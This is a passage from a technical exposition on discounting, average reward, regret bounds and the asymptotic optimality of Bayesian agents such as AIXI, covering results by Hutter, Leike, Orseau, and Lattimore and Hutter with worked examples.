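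With a short horizon, the discounted value can keep oscillating even when the average reward converges. For the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the average converges to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted value alternates forever between $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, when the next reward is 1, and $0.9/1.9$, or about 0.47, when it is 0. The swings are much larger if the rewards come in runs of growing length: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still converges to 0.5, but the discounted value comes arbitrarily close to 1 at the start of long runs of 1s and to 0 at the start of long runs of 0s, because the runs grow without limit while the horizon stays fixed.

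With a very long horizon, the discounted value can converge even when the average reward does not. Suppose the rewards come in runs that double in length, with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Each run is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Under the weights $1/(t\ln^2 t)$, the run that begins near step $2^n$ carries only about $1/(n+1)$ of the weight remaining at its start, which is 9% near step 1,000 and 5% near step one million. The discounted value therefore averages over more and more runs and converges to 1/2. Under the weights $t^{-2}$, every run carries about half of the weight remaining at its start, so the discounted value swings between 1/3 and 2/3 as the average does.

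### How the proof works

Both directions of the proof express one kind of average through the other. To get from average reward to discounted value, Hutter cuts the discount weights into horizontal slices. Let $\delta_j = \gamma_j - \gamma_{j+1}$, which is never negative because the weights never increase. The weight $\gamma_k$ is the sum of all $\delta_j$ with $j \ge k$, so

$$V_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{j=t}^\infty \delta_j\,(r_t+\ldots+r_j) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{j=t}^\infty \delta_j\,\bigl(jU_j-(t-1)U_{t-1}\bigr).$$

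If all averages from step $t-1$ onwards lie within $\varepsilon$ of a limit $\alpha$, it follows that

$$|V_t-\alpha| \le \left(1+\frac{2(t-1)\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\right)\varepsilon.$$

The factor in front of $\varepsilon$ stays bounded if the quasi-horizon grows at least linearly. With the weights $t^{-2}$, it is about 3 at late steps. With a geometric factor of 0.9, it is about 200 at step 1,000 and keeps growing, so the averages would have to converge faster than a bounded factor requires.

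For the other direction, Hutter writes the average reward from step $k$ to step $m$ in terms of the discounted values at these steps. The value $V_k$ gives too little weight to later rewards. Adding suitable multiples of $V_{k+1}, \ldots, V_m$ evens out the weights, and subtracting a multiple of $V_{m+1}$ removes the rewards after step $m$:

$$\frac{r_k+\ldots+r_m}{m-k+1} = \sum_{j=k}^m b_jV_j - c_mV_{m+1}, \qquad c_m = \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{(m-k+1)\,\gamma_m}.$$

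The coefficients $b_j$ are non-negative and add up to $1+c_m$, so if all the discounted values lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\alpha$, the average lies within $(1+2c_m)\varepsilon$ of $\alpha$. If the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly, $c_m$ stays bounded for $k = m/2$. This proves that the average over the second half of every long stretch of time converges, and joining such halves together shows that $U_m$ converges.

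A discount function can also meet neither condition, if its quasi-horizon alternates between long phases of very fast and very slow growth. The limits are still equal if both exist, because the quasi-horizon is large compared with $t$ at infinitely many steps. The bound on $|V_t-\alpha|$ still works at these steps, so the discounted values there converge to the average reward, and the limit of all discounted values must be the same number.

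The requirement that the weights never increase is essential. If the weights of all even steps are zero, the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, … have a discounted value of 0, although their average is 0.5. Smoothness is not enough to replace it. Hutter considers the weights $(2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2t}))/t^2$, which rise and fall in longer and longer waves while the ratio of successive weights tends to 1. In the sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s and so on, the 1s fall into the troughs of these waves. The average is 0.5, but the discounted value converges to $\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}$, or about 0.34. (Hutter gives $\frac12-\frac1\pi$, which is the result for a 1 in place of the 2.)

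### Raising the factor in a finite MDP

In the corridor, the agent goes to the far end under every discount factor above 0.933. Similarly, every finite MDP has a single policy that is optimal for discounted value under all factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved this in 1962.

The reason is that a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and for every discount factor $\gamma$ one of them is optimal from all states. The value of each policy is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$. Two different ratios can cross only finitely often, so the ranking of the policies stops changing once $\gamma$ exceeds some threshold below 1. The policy that is best above that threshold also has the highest long-run average reward, because a stationary policy's value approaches its average reward as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

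How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the rewards. If the near end of the corridor pays 0.999 instead of 0.5, the agent walks only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9999. The quasi-horizon is then 10,000 steps, although the corridor's length is unchanged. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) notes that the required horizon is usually very large and that standard measures of an MDP's complexity do not bound it.

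An agent with a lower factor may still lose very little. With 0.999 at the near end, for example, staying there costs only 0.001 per step. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, use a bound that makes this precise. Let $\rho^*$ be the best long-run average reward, which must be the same from every state, and let $V^*_\gamma(s)$ be the optimal discounted value from state $s$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

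$$|V^*_\gamma(s)-\rho^*| \le (1-\gamma)B.$$

$B$, called the span, is the most that the starting state can change the total reward of an agent that maximizes average reward. In the original corridor $B$ is 10, because an agent that starts at the near end misses a reward of 1 on each of its first ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal value at the near end is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, which differs from $\rho^* = 1$ by slightly less than the permitted 0.1.

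The same bound limits how much average reward a discounted agent loses. A stationary policy's average reward equals its discounted value averaged over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one in the long run. A policy that maximizes discounted value has a value of at least $\rho^*-(1-\gamma)B$ in every state, so its average reward is also at least that high. In the corridor, the bound is uninformative for $\gamma = 0.9$, where it allows a loss of 1 per step. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows a loss of at most 0.1 per step, and the agent loses nothing in the long run.

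### Regret bounds from discounted learning

So far the agent has known its environment. When it has to learn, regret measures what the learning costs. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\mathbb E^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

The regret $R_m$ involves no discounting and is never negative. The best policy $\pi'$ may depend on $m$. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero, meaning that the average loss per step vanishes. The corridor agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has regret $0.5m-10$ from step 20 on, which is linear in $m$.

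Work on finite MDPs usually measures regret against $\rho^*$ per step instead of against the best policy for $m$ steps. This changes the expected regret by at most the span. Several recent algorithms approximate the average-reward problem with a discounted one, using a discount factor that depends on the run length $T$. A higher factor improves the approximation but makes the discounted problem harder to learn, because the agent has to predict rewards further ahead.

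This trade-off is visible in Hong and Tewari's analysis. They allow infinitely many states, but assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $n$ known features of each state and action. They also assume a Bellman optimality equation, which guarantees that the best average reward is the same from every state. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Hong and Tewari bound the regret by

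$$T(1-\gamma)B+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+B\sqrt T+B\sqrt{n^3T}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ reduces the first term and increases the second. With $\gamma = 1-1/\sqrt T$, the first is $B\sqrt T$ and the second is $\sqrt T$, so neither grows faster than the other. For a run of a million steps, this gives $\gamma = 0.999$.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, go further and set $\gamma = 1-1/T$. They study weakly communicating MDPs with finitely many states, in which no early mistake affects the best achievable long-run average reward. Their analysis splits the regret into two parts. The first is the error from substituting the discounted problem for the average-reward one, which is at most $2B$ with this discount factor, however long the run is. The second compares the agent's rewards with the optimal discounted value from each state it reaches.

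An ordinary bound on this second part would be useless because it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $T$. Zamir and colleagues avoid this by limiting how much the estimated values of states can differ. Their algorithm counts transitions, adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, and lowers any state value that exceeds the lowest by more than a set amount. It recalculates these estimates only when the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles.

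| Algorithm | Environments | Factor | Must know in advance | Regret, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Tewari | linear MDPs | $1-1/\sqrt T$ | $T$ and $B$ | $B\sqrt{n^3T}$ |
| Zamir and colleagues, span known | weakly communicating, finite | $1-1/T$ | $T$ and $B$ | $\sqrt{BSAT}$ |
| Zamir and colleagues, span unknown | weakly communicating, finite | $1-1/T$ | $T$ | $\sqrt{(B+1)SAT}$ |

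$S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. The bounds hold with high probability, and both algorithms are given the reward of every action from the start. No algorithm can improve on the rate $\sqrt{BSAT}$ in the worst case. Earlier methods that used discounting had regret that grew faster with $T$. According to Hong and Tewari, the first one for finite MDPs had regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

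The bounds for finite MDPs apply only to long enough runs. Those of Zamir and colleagues require $T$ to be at least about $BS^3A$ if the algorithm knows the span and $B^2S^3A$ if it does not. In the corridor, with eleven positions and three actions, these thresholds are about 40,000 and 400,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The only earlier algorithm that was both practical to compute and optimal in its rate had such a guarantee only for runs of at least $B^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $10^{61}$ here.

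Some methods for discounted problems transfer less well. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) examines policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments. Most results on these methods give bounds that are too pessimistic in their dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$, because this dependence was not the main focus of the work. This hardly matters when the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed, but as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it leads to a rate comparable to regret of order $T^{4/5}$.

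None of these algorithms is a Bayes agent, but they can serve as rivals in the average-reward version of the self-optimizing theorem. For a finite class of ergodic MDPs, the Bayes agent's average loss then shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, as it does with the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, but with a factor of $\sqrt{BSA}$ instead of $dS\sqrt A$. In both cases, the guarantee applies to a different agent for each run length. It remains to show that a single agent with a fixed discount function also has sublinear regret.

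### Recoverability

Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts past losses, so the two can agree in the long run only if early mistakes stop mattering. Leike calls an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb E^{\pi^*}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest discounted value in $\mu$. Both terms are the expected optimal value from step $t$ on. They differ in who acted before that step: $\pi^*$ in the first and an arbitrary policy $\pi$ in the second. In a recoverable environment, even the worst possible start costs an agent almost nothing if it begins to act optimally late enough. (Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name concerns long-run average reward.)

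Because the condition uses discounted value, an environment can be recoverable under one discount function but not another. The table shows this for the corridor. Its last two columns give the largest difference that the earlier policy can make to the optimal value.

| Weight of step $t$ | The optimal agent leaves | Its regret after $m \ge 100$ steps | Difference at step 100 | Difference at step 10,000 |
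|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | never | $0.5m-10$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.99^t$ | at step 1 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | at step 61 | 30 | about 0.39 | about 0.05 |
| $t^{-2}$ | at step 25 | 12 | about 0.09 | about 0.001 |

Under a growing horizon, the ten steps without reward carry a smaller and smaller share of the remaining weight, so which end the agent is at matters less and less. Under geometric discounting, they always carry the same share, so the corridor is not recoverable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal agent itself ends up in the worse place. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has no regret even though the corridor is not recoverable, so recoverability is not necessary for low regret.

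Leike remarks, without proof, that a growing horizon makes every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states recoverable, even if the agent cannot observe the state. For an ordinary MDP with non-increasing weights, the reason is the same as in the corridor. An agent in a bad state can reach any state that matters in the long run, and the expected time this takes has a fixed bound. If the horizon is long enough, this detour barely reduces the agent's value.

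With a bounded horizon, an environment is recoverable only if it allows faster and faster recovery as time passes or if mistakes have no lasting effect. Mistakes have no lasting effect in bandits, so bandits are recoverable under every discount function. The heaven and hell environment is not recoverable under any discount function, because the agent can never leave hell.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

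Leike's theorem connects the two kinds of guarantee. Let the discount weights satisfy three assumptions:

1. Every weight is positive.
2. The weights never increase.
3. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$.

If $\mu$ is recoverable and $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean in $\mu$, then $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m$ goes to zero.

The first two assumptions prevent the agent from neglecting steps that count fully towards regret. If every tenth step had weight zero, a policy could forgo all reward on those steps without affecting its discounted value. Geometric discounting satisfies all three assumptions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. The subgeometric weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ also satisfy all three assumptions, and their horizon grows without bound.

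For the proof, let $\pi_m$ be the policy with the highest expected total reward over the first $m$ steps, and let $d_k$ be the expected reward of $\pi_m$ at step $k$ minus that of $\pi$. The regret is the sum of $d_1,\ldots,d_m$. By recoverability, the optimal value from a late step $t$ is nearly the same in expectation whether $\pi_m$ or $\pi$ was followed before $t$. The value of $\pi_m$ cannot exceed this optimal value, and the value of $\pi$ is close to it by asymptotic optimality. The discounted average of $d_t, d_{t+1},\ldots$ is therefore below $\varepsilon$ for every $t \ge t_0$, where $t_0$ does not depend on $m$.

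The rest follows Hutter's proof that discounted value determines average reward. Leike expresses the undiscounted sum through these discounted averages. For $\varepsilon<1$, his bound implies

$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \le \varepsilon+\frac{t_0+1}{m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

The middle term goes to zero as $m$ grows, and so does the last term, by the third assumption. This leaves only $\varepsilon$, which can be made arbitrarily small. The argument gives no rate of convergence because $t_0$ may be very large.

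The last term arises because the sum has to stop at step $m$, and the proof does not restrict what $\pi_m$ does afterwards. Leike warns that the theorem can fail if the horizon grows linearly, because the policy might keep exploring for a constant fraction of its horizon. But then its expected gap would not go to zero unless these exploration phases became increasingly improbable, in which case the expected loss from them would also shrink.

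A small change to the proof covers linear growth. Regret counts only the first $m$ steps, so we can assume that $\pi_m$ switches to the discounted-optimal policy after step $m$. By recoverability, the expected value of $\pi_m$ from that point is at least that of $\pi$ minus $\varepsilon$. This replaces $H_m(\varepsilon)$ in the last term with a number of order $\varepsilon\,\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$, which is a small fraction of $m$ if the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly. The theorem therefore also holds for power discounting.

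A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can fail to have sublinear regret when the effective horizon grows faster than linearly. Suppose one lever always pays 1, another always pays 0, and the weights are $1/(t\ln^2 t)$. A policy pulls the good lever except during blocks from step $10^{n^2}$ to step $2\times10^{n^2}$, for $n = 1,2,3,\ldots$ The block starting at step 10,000 carries about 7% of the weight remaining at that point, and the block starting at step $10^9$ carries about 3%. Later blocks are so far apart that their combined share also goes to zero. The gap between the policy's value and the optimal value therefore goes to zero, so the policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. But at the end of each block it has pulled the bad lever in about half of all steps so far, so its regret is not sublinear.

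The converse of Leike's theorem is false. The policy that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows like $\log m$, but its gap does not vanish under geometric discounting. A policy with sublinear regret can therefore still make occasional serious mistakes that asymptotic optimality in mean rules out.

If an agent knows its environment, it is asymptotically optimal by definition, so the theorem guarantees it sublinear regret whenever that environment is recoverable. Leike also applies the theorem to Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one.

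The theorem also strengthens the result for a Bayes agent whose class contains only ergodic MDPs. Hutter's corollary shows that the average loss vanishes across a series of agents with increasing lifetimes. But with discount weights such as $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ or $t^{-2}$, a single Bayes agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, and every environment in the class is recoverable. Its regret is therefore sublinear, so its own average loss vanishes over time. This argument does not extend to AIXI, even in a recoverable environment, because the theorem assumes asymptotic optimality and Hutter's corollary does not establish it for AIXI's class.

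## Why the guarantee fails for AIXI itself

AIXI's class includes the heaven-and-hell problem in which the agent can wait in front of the doors. No policy is self-optimizing for such a class, so the self-optimizing theorem does not apply to AIXI, as Leike and Hutter note.

This removes the guarantee, but it does not prove that AIXI fails. In the earlier example, the left lever pays 0.7 and the right lever pays either 0.5 or 0.9. When the discount weights halve at every step, no policy is self-optimizing for these two environments. But a Bayes agent that gives each environment a weight of 0.5 pulls right at step 1, because it expects a value of 0.75 from testing the right lever and then keeping to the better one, and only 0.7 from always pulling left. From step 2 on, it acts optimally in both environments.

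To prove that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, one needs an environment in which a better option stays available and AIXI never takes it. A trap is not enough, because once an agent has fallen into one, no policy can do better, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is zero.

Such an environment is easy to find for a computable deterministic policy. Lattimore and Hutter let the environment run the policy's own program, then give a reward of 0 for the policy's chosen action and 1 for any other. The policy receives no reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. This construction does not work against AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.

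### Exploration that has to stop

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those with random outcomes. In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that this is false. His result rests on four assumptions:

1. The agent's class includes all computable environments.
2. The agent starts with a fixed prior that gives each of them a positive weight, and it updates the weights only by Bayes' rule.
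3. At every step the agent takes an action with the highest expected discounted value under the mixture.
4. The discount function is computable, and some discount weight remains at every step.

Under these assumptions, the class contains an environment in which the agent's gap is 1/2 at every step from some point on. The agent therefore fails all four criteria for convergence on its own history, including the weak one.

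The proof starts with an environment called Barren, where the agent can stay where it is, which pays 0.5, or dig. Digging at step $t$ starts an excursion that pays 0 for $H_t(1/t)$ steps, whatever the agent does, and then returns the agent to where it began. By the definition of the effective horizon, the excursion uses up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With a geometric factor of 0.99, an excursion lasts 459 steps if it starts at step 100 and 917 if it starts at step 10,000. With the weights $t^{-2}$, the same excursions last about 9,900 steps and 100 million steps. The discount function has to be computable because the program for Barren must calculate these lengths.

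Suppose that AIXI, acting in Barren, digs infinitely often. Whenever it digs, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate $V^*_\xi$ must also approach zero along these steps. But AIXI could always choose to stay forever, which is worth 0.5 in Barren. Barren is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight $w$. The estimate is therefore never less than $w/2$ when AIXI has the choice:

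$$\frac{w}{2}\;\le\; V^*_\xi(h_{<t}), \qquad V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\text{Barren}}(h_{<t})\to 0, \qquad V^{\pi_\xi}_{\text{Barren}}(h_{<t})\;\le\;\frac1t \text{ whenever AIXI digs.}$$

These three statements cannot all hold at arbitrarily late digging steps, so AIXI digs only finitely often.

Suppose Barren has a prior weight of 0.01. Then the estimate is at least 0.005 whenever AIXI chooses between staying and digging. From some step on, the estimate also stays within 0.002 of the true value. If AIXI dug after that step and after step 400, its estimate would be at most 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045, which contradicts the minimum of 0.005, so AIXI must eventually stop digging. With a smaller prior weight, AIXI may dig for longer, but it still stops.

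For every number $T$, the class contains an environment in which digging becomes worthwhile at step $T$. An unsuccessful excursion at step $t$ rules out the environments with $T\le t$. Infinitely many remain, but the sum of all weights is finite, so the total weight of the remaining environments shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The loss from an excursion does not shrink, because each one takes up nearly all the remaining discount weight. AIXI therefore eventually stops digging and settles for the reward it already gets, which Orseau calls the "good enough effect".

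Let $T$ be a step after the end of AIXI's last excursion in Barren, and let Late be the environment identical to Barren before step $T$. From step $T$ on, digging in Late gives an immediate reward of 1 and staying gives 0.5. Late is computable, since its program only has to store the number $T$. Until step $T$, AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments and takes the same actions. After that, its percepts would differ only if it dug, and in Barren it never digs again. In Late it therefore also stays forever, receiving 0.5 per step when it could receive 1.

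Late contains no trap. From step $T$ on, it is an ordinary two-armed bandit, and AIXI could correct its mistake at any time with a single action. Past mistakes don't affect the optimal value after step $T$, so Late is recoverable in the sense used for regret bounds. AIXI's regret still grows by 0.5 per step, so recoverability alone does not guarantee that AIXI has sublinear regret.

The result is compatible with Hutter's corollary for ergodic MDPs because Barren's excursions grow longer without limit, so it is not a finite MDP. If every excursion lasted one step, an excursion's share of the remaining weight would go to zero under $t^{-2}$ discounting. An agent could then dig infinitely often and still have a value close to 0.5, so the proof would no longer reach a contradiction.

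### A prior that forbids exploration

Orseau's theorem covers every prior, but the environment in which the agent fails depends on the prior and on when the agent stops exploring. The theorem leaves open whether AIXI succeeds in simple environments such as bandits. Leike and Hutter show that it does not succeed there under every prior, because an unfavourable prior can keep AIXI from ever trying a second arm.

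The dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate a chosen computable policy $\pi$ as long as the policy's expected value stays above a threshold $\varepsilon$. It combines an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over AIXI's class with an environment $\nu$, which produces the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first deviates from $\pi$. In the new mixture, $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Every computable environment still has positive weight, because it has positive weight in $\xi$.

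As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so their weights never change. The value of continuing to follow $\pi$ is the same in both parts, namely $V^\pi_\xi$. A departure is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value in the new mixture is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

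The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever $V^\pi_\xi > \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.09.

A two-armed bandit shows the effect with a weaker threat. There are two environments, Bandit and Threat, each with a weight of 0.5, and Bandit is the true one. The agent habitually pulls the first arm, which gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments. In Bandit, the second arm always gives a reward of 1. In Threat, if the agent ever pulls the second arm, it receives 0 at that step and at every later step.

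Pulling the first arm forever is worth 0.6 in both environments. Pulling the second arm is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$, so the agent pulls the first. It receives 0.6, as it would in either environment, so the weights stay at 0.5. It therefore faces the same choice at every step and never pulls the second arm. Its gap in Bandit stays at 0.4 forever, although Bandit is ergodic and the agent could have tested the threat at any step.

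The example still works for an agent that considers all computable environments, as AIXI does, if those other than Bandit and Threat have a small combined weight $\delta$. Pulling the first arm forever is then worth at least $0.6(1-\delta)$, and pulling the second is worth at most $0.5(1-\delta)+\delta$. The first value is higher if $\delta$ is below $1/11$, or about 9%. Since Bandit and Threat predict every percept correctly while the agent pulls the first arm, the combined weight of the others never grows. An agent with AIXI's full class can therefore start with a weight of more than 45% on the true environment and still never learn to act well in it.

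### Why a longer horizon does not help

In the bandits of the earlier sections, the agent with a growing horizon eventually tried the uncertain arm, because a failed test lost it one reward while a successful one brought gains for the rest of its horizon. The threat of a permanent loss removes this advantage. The loss would last exactly as long as the possible gain, so lengthening the horizon increases both in the same proportion.

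The table compares three hypotheses that the agent might consider alongside Bandit, each with a weight of 0.5. In the harmless one, the second arm pays 0 but the first stays available. In the next, pulling the second arm leads to 500 steps without reward before the agent can return to the first. The last is Threat. Each entry is the expected average reward for pulling the second arm immediately and then acting as well as possible, if all remaining steps count equally.

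| Steps left | First arm forever | Second arm, harmless | Second arm, 500 steps without reward | Second arm, Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A punishment of 500 steps deters the agent only while its horizon is short. With the weights $t^{-2}$, from about step 250 onwards it is better to test the second arm at once than never to test it. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, the next 500 steps always carry more than 99% of the remaining weight, so the agent never tests the arm. An environment that punishes the agent for 500 steps and then releases it is an ergodic MDP, so even a class of ergodic MDPs allows a kind of dogmatic prior if the horizon is bounded. Hutter's corollary holds because a growing horizon eventually exceeds the length of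 any finite punishment, but AIXI's class also contains environments that punish the agent forever.

For Threat, the values of 0.6 and 0.5 are the same under every discount function. Delaying the test of the second arm does not help, because the plan's value averages 0.6 for the steps before the test and 0.5 for the steps after it. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to discounting, which leaves a Bayesian agent too little time to explore. This explains why the agent with a bounded horizon gives up, but the agent that believes exploring could cause a permanent loss would not explore even with unlimited time.

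A shorter horizon can be an advantage. Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and a policy gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior for this policy makes AIXI imitate it, so AIXI averages 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would average by guessing at random. But Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. When such an agent has learned that the policy's next prediction will be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it departs, and the reward of 1 it then receives refutes the threat.

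In the same way, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop of an MDP that provides some reward, or on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic agent, whatever its rule for choosing actions, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof does not use priors or mixtures, so it applies to AIXI and every other deterministic policy.

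The proof begins with an environment in which the action "up" always pays 0.5 and the action "down" always pays 0. Suppose that a deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal. The argument then has three steps:

1. The value of $\pi$ must approach 0.5 in this environment. If $\pi$ begins an uninterrupted run of "down" that covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the run is at most $\tfrac34\times0.5=0.375$. This can happen only finitely often, so $\pi$ starts no such run after some step $T$.
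2. A second environment is identical until step $T$. After that, an uninterrupted run of "down" that covers more than a quarter of the remaining weight unlocks a reward of 1. The last action of the run already pays 1, and so does every later "down". Until the agent completes such a run, "up" and "down" pay 0.5 and 0 as before.
3. Since $\pi$ never completes such a run, it receives the same percepts in both environments and its value in the second is at most 0.5. Taking "down" at every step forfeits at most a quarter of the remaining weight before the reward of 1 begins, so this is worth at least 0.75. The gap is therefore at least 0.25 at every step from $T$ on.

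With a geometric factor of 0.99, the run has to last 29 steps. With the weights $t^{-2}$, it has to last about $t/3$ steps, or about 1,000 if it starts at step 3,000. The second environment must calculate these lengths, so this proof also needs a computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some discount functions that no program can compute, but expect such functions to be pathological.

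The second environment, like Late, depends on $\pi$ only through one number, the step after which the policy stops exploring thoroughly. It does not simulate $\pi$, so the proof also applies to policies that no program can compute.

The proof does not rule out weak asymptotic optimality, because a policy that meets only the weak criterion may keep making long runs of "down" as long as they become rare enough.

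| Result | Agents that fail | Criteria that they fail | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's theorem | Bayes agents with any positive prior over a class that includes all computable environments | all four | an environment that improves after the agent stops exploring |
| Dogmatic prior | Bayes agents with a prior chosen to stop them | all four | environments as simple as a bandit |
| Lattimore and Hutter's theorem | all deterministic policies | strong, in mean, in probability | an environment that improves after the policy's last long run |

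The first step of Lattimore and Hutter's proof relies on the policy being deterministic. A deterministic policy has a low value when it is about to take "down" 29 times in a row, but a random policy may complete such a run by chance while its expected value stays close to 0.5. Suppose a policy takes "down" at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, independently of its other choices. Its value approaches 0.5 because this probability goes to zero, but the probability falls slowly enough that runs of 29 occur infinitely often with probability one. In the second environment, such a policy would eventually find the reward of 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments using randomness and a bounded horizon.

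### Are such priors unnatural?

An obvious objection to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would choose it. AIXI's weights depend on a universal Turing machine, and a machine that gives a short program to an arbitrary threat is strange. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine without simply excluding the ones that cause the problem.

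One candidate is the length of a compiler, which is the number of extra bits a program for one machine needs to run on another. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If two machines can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits, an environment that needs a long program on one machine cannot have a large weight on the other.

This test excludes some bad priors. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two actions, every program on the altered machine begins with $m$ bits, each of which determines whether the machine swaps the actions at the corresponding step. All combinations of bits have the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect what it expects to observe, and every policy is optimal under the mixture. But an ordinary program needs $m$ extra bits on this machine, or a million for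 a lifetime of a million steps.

The dogmatic prior passes the same test much more easily. An ordinary program needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits on the dogmatic machine, rounded up. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is 4 bits, so no environment loses more than a factor of 16 in weight. The compiler in the other direction must describe the ordinary machine, the threshold and the policy that AIXI is to follow. A complicated policy makes this description long, but "always pull the first arm" is about as simple as a policy can be. Requiring short compilers in both directions therefore excludes dogmatic priors that enforce complicated policies but still allows some that enforce simple ones. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to choosing the machine against which all others are compared. They also mention Markus Müller's attempt to derive natural weights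 from the probability that one machine simulates another, which failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

The weight on the threat still limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose the first arm gives reward $r$ and Threat has weight $q$, with the rest on Bandit. Pulling the second arm is worth $1-q$, so the agent refuses only if $q$ is at least $1-r$. Its loss per step in Bandit is $1-r$, which is therefore at most $q$. To make an agent forgo 0.4 per step, as in the example, the prior has to put at least 40% on the threat. With a weight of 1%, the agent can lose at most 0.01 per step. A reasonable prior also includes hypotheses under which a departure brings large rewards, and these offset some of the threats. So the reply works against the more extreme examples, although no theorem shows that AIXI with some standard machine succeeds in every bandit.

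The reply fails against Orseau's theorem, which holds for every positive prior. Late is still an unlikely environment. Its program has to contain the number $T$, and an arbitrary number around a billion takes about 30 bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of about a billion. The failure is therefore unimportant for AIXI's expected reward under its own prior, but AIXI is still not asymptotically optimal, because that requires success in every environment of the class, however small its weight.

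### Optimal by its own prior

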